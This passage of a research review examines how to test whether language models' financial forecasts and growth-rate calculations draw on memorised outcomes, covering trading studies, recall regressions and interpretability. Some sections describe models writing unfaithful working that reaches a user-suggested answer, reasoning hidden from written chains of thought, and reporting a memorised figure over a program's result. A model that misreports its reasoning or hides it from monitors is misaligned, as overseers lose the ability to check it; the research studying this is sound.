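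When a model has more than one cutoff, the tester needs to use the later date, as with Claude Haiku 4.5. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 2 a cutoff of September 2022 for its main training text and July 2023 for the data used to tune it afterwards.

Thousands of companies report every quarter, so sample size is rarely a problem when testing calculations, but it is a serious one when testing trading strategies. If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 a year, its expected t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) after *T* years is about 0.7 × √*T*. It takes about eight years to reach 2, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, and few people still use a model eight years after its training cutoff.

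### Trading returns before and after the cutoff

Forecasts suit this design because they can later be checked against the real outcome. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had language models trade five large technology stocks through an open-source program called AI Hedge Fund. The models chose new portfolio weights once a month from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five stocks earned about 25% in each period.

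The table gives each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points:

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
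| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The Llama and DeepSeek models lost most or all of their lead, which Benhenda attributes to memorised outcomes. But the last three strategies use no language model, and their results also moved by about 10 points between the two periods. The standard models lost more than any of these, as we would expect if recall had helped them in 2021, but each result comes from about six monthly decisions on five stocks. The agents in *Profit Mirage* lost at least half their returns over the same two half-years, so we can't tell from these studies whether other periods would give the same result. DeepSeek's stated cutoff is July 2024, so its training data may have included the start of the second period.

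The larger of the two Llama models earned 7 points more than the smaller one in 2024 and lost slightly less of its lead. These results contradict Benhenda's other argument, that standard models do worse after the cutoff as they get larger because they have memorised more.

The Pitinf models are "point-in-time" models, meant to contain no information from after a fixed date, in this case January 2020. Both test periods come after that date, so we would expect stable results from models with no memorised data from those periods. We would also expect stable results from an agent that simply held all five stocks, and Pitinf-Small's result was within 0.3 points of that strategy's in both periods.

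The company PiT-Inference sells these models, so any link between it and Benhenda would matter. Benhenda declares none in the paper, and the paper's listing gives Benhenda's affiliation as LAGA, a French mathematics laboratory, but this doesn't establish whether Benhenda has a stake in the company. The paper also doesn't explain how PiT-Inference trained the models, so readers can't check the January 2020 cutoff.

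Sarkar and Vafa explain why such comparisons are only indirect evidence. Returns may fall after the cutoff because the later period was harder to predict. If the later period was easier to predict, returns may not fall even if recall had inflated the earlier results.

Testing models with different cutoffs on the same period avoids this problem. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) compared portfolios based on models trained only on earlier text with those based on models trained on text from all dates. The two performed similarly, which suggests that later text added little in that task. The portfolios used embeddings, the numbers a model produces to represent a text, so the result may not apply to forecasts that a model writes out.

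### Comparing remembered and unremembered days

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan tested whether a model's forecasts within its training period are more accurate for the companies and days it has memorised. For example, a headline on 28 July 2020 reported that Kodak's shares had tripled after the company won a loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day they closed up 318%. If a model classifies the headline as good news, its answer may be based on the text or on a memorised record of the jump.

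The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, two separate prompts for each headline:

1. In the forecast prompt, the model read the headline and said whether it was good, neutral or bad for the share price. These answers counted as 1, 0 and −1.
2. In the recall prompt, the model saw only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the next trading day. It had to say whether the price went "up" or "down" that day, or answer "unknown".

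The memory score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down" in the recall prompt. For Kodak it was almost 1. A high score means the model was likely to answer "up" or "down", but the answer could still be wrong, so the researchers checked whether the more probable direction predicted the actual return. It did in the half of the sample with higher memory scores (t = 3.59) but not in the other half (t = −0.33).

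They then fitted a regression to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. With *F* as the forecast and *M* as the memory score, the result was

next-day return (%) = 0.141*F* + 0.024*M* + 0.162(*F* × *M*) + company and date effects

The third term, the interaction between the forecast and the memory score, tests whether forecasts predict returns better when the memory score is higher. When the score is 0, a "good" forecast is associated with a return 0.141 points higher than a "neutral" one. When the score is 1, the difference is 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points, so the forecasts are more than twice as informative. The interaction has a t-statistic of 3.64. An increase of one standard deviation in the memory score (0.415) strengthens the forecast's effect by 0.067 points, or 32% of its average effect.

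In a second application, the model read the first 1,000 words of each of 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 and predicted whether the company would raise or cut its capital spending. The increase here was 12%, with a t-statistic of 2.01, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The 12% is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the memory score, not recall's overall contribution. The average memory score for capital spending was only 0.028, and about 98% of scores were below 0.5. Multiplying the average score by the interaction coefficient, 0.512, gives 0.014, which is under 3% of the forecast's total effect of about 0.55. Even if the test works as intended, recall therefore explains little of the model's success at predicting capital spending. For share returns, where the average score was 0.414, the same calculation gives about a third of the total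 effect.

### What happened after the cutoff

The researchers repeated both tests on later data, including 7,568 headlines from 2024. The interaction was no longer significant, with t-statistics of 1.06 for returns and 1.35 for capital spending. They say this confirms that memory caused the earlier effect.

This part of the evidence is weak. After the cutoff, the model almost always answered "unknown", so the memory scores for returns were all below 0.0001. A regression can't measure the effect of a score that barely varies, so the interaction estimate of 10,172 is meaningless. The fall in the scores is more informative, since a model that has learned nothing about 2024 should stop giving confident answers about it.

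That fall happened over several years, not at the stated cutoff. The slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* give an average score for returns of 0.88 in 2020, 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. The model may have seen less text about the later years, or it may have learned to decline questions about recent dates, as Claude Opus 4.7 often did in Kotawala's tests.

The forecasts still predicted returns after the cutoff. In 2024, a "good" forecast was associated with a return 0.436 points higher than a "neutral" one, compared with 0.209 before the cutoff. The 2024 figure is also larger than the regression's estimate of 0.303 for days the model recalls perfectly. A model's forecasts can therefore vary in usefulness between periods by more than the effect attributed to memory.

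That strengthens an objection raised by the finance researcher Jingyu He in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026). A model is most likely to remember prominent events, and its forecasts for those events may be more accurate even without memorisation. The memory score peaked in 2020, when the pandemic caused large market movements. The regression's date effects remove the average return on each day, but not differences in how strongly shares respond to news. Jingyu He suggests repeating the test with memory scores for the wrong date or the wrong company. If those scores gave the same result, prominence would be the more likely explanation.

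The test can also miss recall altogether. Jingyu He gives the example of a model that remembers some outcomes perfectly and makes the best possible forecast of the rest without recall. For the remembered outcomes, the forecast equals the return, so a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher, which is a slope of 1. The other forecasts are right on average, so their slope is also 1. The interaction, which measures the difference between the slopes, is therefore zero even though the model recalled some of its answers. The mathematical result in the current version of the paper excludes this case by assumption.

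Another objection is that the recall prompt differs from the forecast prompt. A model may correctly state what happened to Kodak when asked directly but not use that information when judging a headline. It may also fail to give the date when asked but identify the event from the headline. Jingyu He proposes hiding the company's name and checking whether the forecast moves away from the recalled direction, which would be closer to a swapped-data test.

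### Filters for memorised forecasts

Some researchers have tried to identify forecasts that came from memory so they can discard them. They use membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. One common method looks at the words in a text to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since a text it was not trained on usually contains more very unlikely words. An early version of *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* used this method to measure how familiar each prompt was to the model. A later version used the recall question instead.

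*MemGuard-Alpha* tested five such methods on seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and 50 large US stocks. The researchers checked whether the scores could identify which models had a given date in their training data. Accuracy was as high as 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But scores for the same text vary with a model's size and type, so they mostly reflected which model was being tested. When the researchers compared each score with that model's own usual level, accuracy fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

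A combined score reached a perfect 1.000, but only because it included the distance between the date and the model's cutoff, which the researchers had used to define the right answer.

The filters did not improve trading either, as none of them beat using all the forecasts after trading costs. Dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter. The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11, but the calculation deducted costs from the comparison strategies and not from the filter, and it treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive. The researchers have withdrawn that result. They estimate that they would need about 862 trading days to detect a benefit of the size they observed, and they had 277, so a small benefit is still possible. Larger models, which memorise more, might also be easier to filter.

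### Events that nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa tested for knowledge that no forecaster could have had, so they did not need to compare periods. They gave Llama 2-70B sections of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information available at the time of the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist until 2020, appeared in 6.8% of the replies, and in 12.2% without the instruction to ignore later information.

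Knowledge of the future also affected replies that didn't use the term. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of predictions for 2020, compared with 2.2% of those for 2019, which were based on calls from the year before. A careful analyst might have mentioned disease for either year, but would have had little reason to mention it 3.6 times as often for 2020.

In a second test, the model read biographies of the two main candidates in US House elections and picked the winner. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even in very close races, whose outcomes researchers often treat as random. The biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, so any details added after an election could have let the model read the result instead of remembering it.

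These tests can show that a model has used later information, but they can't rule it out. If the term "COVID-19" appears in a forecast from 2019, the model has used later information. A forecast without the term may still reflect such information, for example by rating airlines as riskier than the model otherwise would have.

### Four checks on exchange-rate forecasts

In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o about 175,000 economic announcements from 1996 to 2024. Each prompt contained the new figure, the previous one and the consensus forecast, but no date. The model said whether the news would strengthen or weaken the currency. Buying the currencies with the best recent news and selling those with the worst produced a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. Nearly all of this period came before the model's cutoff, so Izadyar ran four checks for recall:

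- **Guessing the year.** GPT-4o tried to name the year of each announcement. When it named a given year, it was right 5.7% of the time on average, only a little better than the 3.4% expected from guessing among 29 years.
- **Comparing cutoffs.** GPT-3.5's knowledge ends in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023. The gap between the two models' currency scores did not change significantly after 2021.
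- **Recalling general patterns.** GPT-4o estimated how inflation and unemployment had correlated with the next month's currency returns. Its answers varied widely and were wrong on average.
- **Trading on memory alone.** GPT-4o said from memory whether each currency had risen or fallen in each month. A portfolio based on these answers had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, but the main strategy's returns did not rise and fall with it. The relationship was slightly negative.

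The fourth check is the most convincing, because it shows that the model had memorised currency movements and that the main strategy's profits came from other sources. The first check also helps, because a model that can't date an announcement will have difficulty reproducing from memory what happened next.

The second check is weaker than it sounds because its regression compares the average level of the two models' currency scores, not how well those scores predicted returns. One model could become much less accurate without its average changing. Izadyar also warns that two years may be too short to detect a small difference. The third check shows only that GPT-4o couldn't state the correlations, and a model can follow a pattern without being able to quantify it.

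### What success on new data leaves open

A model that does well on data from after its training cutoff has shown skill on new data, but its results don't reveal how it reached its answers. Llama's successful forecasts in 2024 may have come from understanding each company's business or from simply reacting to positive and negative words. A trading agent can also profit from outdated memory. If it remembers that Nvidia's shares did well and keeps buying them, it will make money as long as they keep rising.

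A model that gives the correct growth rate from a new filing may have copied a rate printed there instead of calculating it. To test calculation, the tester has to delete any printed growth rates or ask for a ratio that the company doesn't report.

Altering a filing published after the training cutoff can also help to explain earlier results. In MemoReason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on altered documents, either because it had lost help from memory or because the alterations made the text harder. The model has no memory of the new figures in a filing from after the cutoff, so if accuracy still falls when the tester alters them, the alterations are probably making the task harder. If accuracy stays the same, it is more likely that the model scored lower on the older documents because it had lost help from memory.

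## Evidence from written working, code and the model's internals

In the tests described so far, a tester changes the data and compares replies to work out where an answer came from. The tester can also examine how a model produced a single reply by reading its written working, checking any code it ran or, if the model is openly available, measuring the network's internal activity.

### Working that runs backwards

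Models often write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For revenue that rises from $160m to $204m, the steps might read: "The increase is $44m. 44 / 160 = 27.5%." The model generates these steps in the same way as any other text, and they may not be an accurate record of how it reached the answer.

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. When the user asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Researchers who traced the signals inside the network found a different process, in which some components estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. The model had learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, and had separately learned how to add.

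On a harder problem, the model's written working differed from its internal calculation in a more worrying way. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and said they had got 4 by hand. The model can't work out that cosine directly. Internally, it divided the user's 4 by 5, and it wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the working changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

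In a financial prompt, an earlier summary containing "up 15%" could have the same effect as the user's suggestion. On the original accounts, where revenue rises from $200m to $230m, a model working backwards from 15% could write the same lines as one working forwards. On the altered accounts, revenue rises from $160m to $204m, so any working that ends at 15% must contain a false step. The model might write that revenue rose by $24m, because 24 / 160 is 15%. A tester who recalculates every line will find the error, so written working is more informative on altered data than on the original.

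Lopez-Lira and colleagues think that models also work backwards from the outcome when they "forecast" events they remember. A model asked to predict GDP growth for the last quarter of 2008 might write sensibly about consumer spending while anchoring its answer to the contraction it has memorised. This is plausible, but they inferred it from GPT-4o's answers without inspecting the network. The model might have recalled the outcome and added analysis that had no effect on its answer, or the analysis might have contributed to the answer.

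Written working is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning was a better way to detect misbehaviour than watching only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. Detecting misbehaviour is different from detecting an outdated revenue figure, but written working can still show a tester which figure to check. If a model answers 43.75% and its working mentions revenue of $230m, the tester can look for where the $230m came from.

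### Steps that the model leaves out

A model can do arithmetic without writing it down, so a bare reply of "27.5%" is not evidence of recall. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from coverage. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed. The paper measures coverage on challenging tasks that the model solves. Calculating a growth rate from two revenue figures is much easier, and a capable model may not need to write any steps.

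Models are also getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) relates this ability to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it out, and that some changes to a network's design had the same effect. Later stages of training could also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder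 to monitor as models improve.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches a similar conclusion and asks the leading AI companies to publish how their models' unwritten abilities change with perplexity. The post also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. A design like that gives a model more room to calculate before it writes anything.

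So a missing step will become even weaker evidence of recall. Models still need to be tested on altered documents even when they are asked for more working, because in MemoReason, longer reasoning raised accuracy but a gap remained between original and altered documents.

### Tracing the inputs to a program

When a model writes a program and runs it, the computer does the arithmetic and anyone can check it. The open question is where the inputs came from. Suppose the model has the altered accounts, with revenue of $160m last year and $204m this year, and writes:

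```
previous = 160
current = 230
growth = (current - previous) / previous
print(growth)
```

The program prints 0.4375, which is correct for its inputs, but one of those inputs, 230, isn't in the altered accounts. The model wrote that number into the code, either from memory or from an older document in the prompt. Rerunning the test without the older document would help show which.

| Part of the program | Likely route |
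| --- | --- |
| 160 | look-up in the altered accounts |
| 230 | recall, or copying from an older document |
| The formula | recall, which is harmless here |
| 0.4375 | calculation by the computer |

A tester can trace the numbers in a program just as they can trace the figures in a written summary. Some will be legitimate constants, such as the 365 in days sales outstanding, and others will be results the model worked out before it wrote the code. If the program contains "increase = 44", the model has already subtracted 160 from 204, and that step is no more visible than in an ordinary reply.

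It is better to have the program read the figures from a file:

```
previous = accounts["revenue"]["last year"]
current = accounts["revenue"]["this year"]
```

The tester can then run the same program on both versions of the accounts without calling the model again. A program that reads both figures will print 0.15 for the original accounts and 0.275 for the altered ones, while the program with typed-in figures will print 0.4375 for both. A program that reads the file can still pick the wrong row, but the mistake will be easy to see.

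The tester also has to compare the program's output with the model's final reply. A model that has memorised growth of 15% might run a correct program that returns 27.5%, attribute the difference to a misprint in the accounts and report 15% anyway.

### How models do arithmetic internally

A language model passes the tokens of its prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and many simple units called neurons, which transform the information at each position.

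Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models complete sums such as "226 − 68 =". In the one they describe in most detail, Llama-3-8B, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce 158 in one go, with no room for written steps. To find the parts responsible, they used a method called activation patching, which is a kind of swapped-data test inside the network:

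1. Run the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the output of every part.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one part with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the replacement moves the model's answer from 158 towards 38.

Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied a number or the operator to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers kept the parts they had identified and replaced the output of everything else with its average, the model retained 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those later layers were enough.

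Each of these neurons acts as a rule of thumb. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Suppose that a second rule favours results ending in 8 and a third favours results between 155 and 165 (both are invented for illustration). The numbers 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, but only 158 fits all three. The model combines its real rules in much the same way. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to recognisable types of rule.

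They then switched neurons off to check that the rules really produced the answers. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that type applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because several other rules supported the same answer. It fell much more when they switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular sum. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

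The rules don't always give the right answer. On average, more rules applied to the sums Llama-3-8B got wrong than to the sums it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. A model can therefore get one sum right and another wrong because of the particular numbers, even when it has memorised neither answer. That is another reason to test altered figures under both the real company name and an invented one.

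Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 is similar. One set of components estimates the sum at about 92, another stores the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. The component for 6 and 9 is also active when the model processes tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic references. When the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it calculated the year, 1995, from the volume number in the prompt and stored information about when the journal began. Researchers replaced the component with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the year changed to 1998. The arithmetic behind 1995 was sound, but one input came from memory, as in a mixed answer about revenue.

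*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes a geometric method rather than rules of thumb. The paper reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. It proposes that the models add two numbers with a "Clock" algorithm, which works somewhat like turning a clock hand by one amount and then by another. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that earlier findings of this type describe only part of the mechanism. In both accounts, the answer depends on the numbers in the prompt.

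A network trained only on arithmetic can also learn a more orderly method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied its parts into a larger model, which used them for subtraction as well as addition.

The evidence from general-purpose models covers short sums with small whole numbers. To calculate a growth rate, a model has to find two figures, subtract the earlier one from the later one, and divide the difference by the earlier one, which usually gives a fractional result. The studies give a good idea of how a model might do each step, but they do not show that a current model handles a full set of accounts in the same way.

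### Using the data without a textbook method

"The model isn't really calculating" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| The answer depends on the supplied figures | The follow rate on altered data |
| The method works for any figures | Accuracy on numbers of many sizes, including awkward ones |
| The model uses a textbook procedure | Studies of its internals |
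| The written working describes the method used | Comparing the working with the internals, or changing a suggested answer |

A model that relies on rules of thumb can meet the first condition and fail the other three. If revenue changes from $230m to $204m, different rules apply and the answer changes, even though the model never subtracts column by column. A model that has memorised sums also gives different answers for different inputs.

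Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with neither robust algorithms nor memorised individual sums. The rules they found contain nothing about any company, so this result isn't evidence that models repeat old financial results. A high follow rate also doesn't show that a model adds and divides by a general procedure that can't fail. An analyst who wants to know whether restated accounts will change the answer needs to know whether the model repeats old results or uses the new figures. The reliability of its arithmetic matters too, since a model that uses the right figures can still get the sum wrong, but a program can do the arithmetic instead.

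### When a stored fact competes with a new one

Researchers have also studied how memory and the prompt compete inside models. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave small open models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each country with the capitals of the others, which made 62,992 prompts.

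Models gave the memorised capital more often when the country appeared frequently in their training text. They were also less likely to accept a false capital if it was a well-known city such as Beijing. Pythia-1.4b gave the false capital in 26% of its replies and the memorised one in 43%, so nearly a third of the replies gave neither city.

Yu and colleagues examined the network's 384 attention heads to find out which ones favoured each answer. Each head's output adds to a running total that determines the next word, so they could measure how much each head raised the score of "Warsaw" compared with "London". They picked one head that favoured the memorised city and one that favoured the city in the prompt, then multiplied each head's output by various amounts.

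| Change to Pythia-1.4b | City in the prompt | Memorised city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head multiplied by −0.7 | 86.2% | 4% |
| Memory head strengthened | not stated | 50% |
| Prompt head strengthened | up by 12% | down by about 20% |

Changing one head out of 384 therefore reversed the model's usual preference, which shows that this head can control the answer. The negative multiplier was a stronger intervention than switching the head off, because it made the head lower the score of the city it would normally raise. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, possibly because other parts of the network store the facts themselves.

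The head's weights mainly favour geographical words. When the researchers applied the same change to a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt and more invalid replies. The head is therefore not a general switch between memory and the prompt in Pythia-1.4b, and we can infer little from its effect on capital cities about where a model might store a company's revenue.

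The larger models in the experiment, up to 2.8 billion parameters, preferred the memorised capital more often. That trend doesn't extend to the much larger models in MemoReason, none of which gave the original answer in more than 3.2% of replies to altered reasoning questions. The tasks also differ, because a single false sentence about Poland is much weaker grounds for setting aside a stored answer than a coherent document with an instruction to use only that document.

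Recall depends on cues in the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that when GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, names a country's capital, two attention heads carry the country's name to the position where the model produces the answer. One of them can also do part of the conversion from country to capital. A company's name could trigger a stored growth rate in a similar way, and tests with invented names are meant to detect this.

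With an open model, a tester could check this more directly by patching the name. Suppose the model answers 15% when given the altered accounts under a real company's name. The tester runs the same accounts under an invented name, records the network's activity wherever that name appears, and inserts this activity at the matching places in the run with the real name. If the answer changes to 27.5%, the real name was helping to trigger the old figure. If it stays at 15%, something other than the name is probably responsible. Outsiders can't do this with closed commercial models, where they can usually see only the reply and at most a few output probabilities, like those Kotawala used for GPT-5.4.
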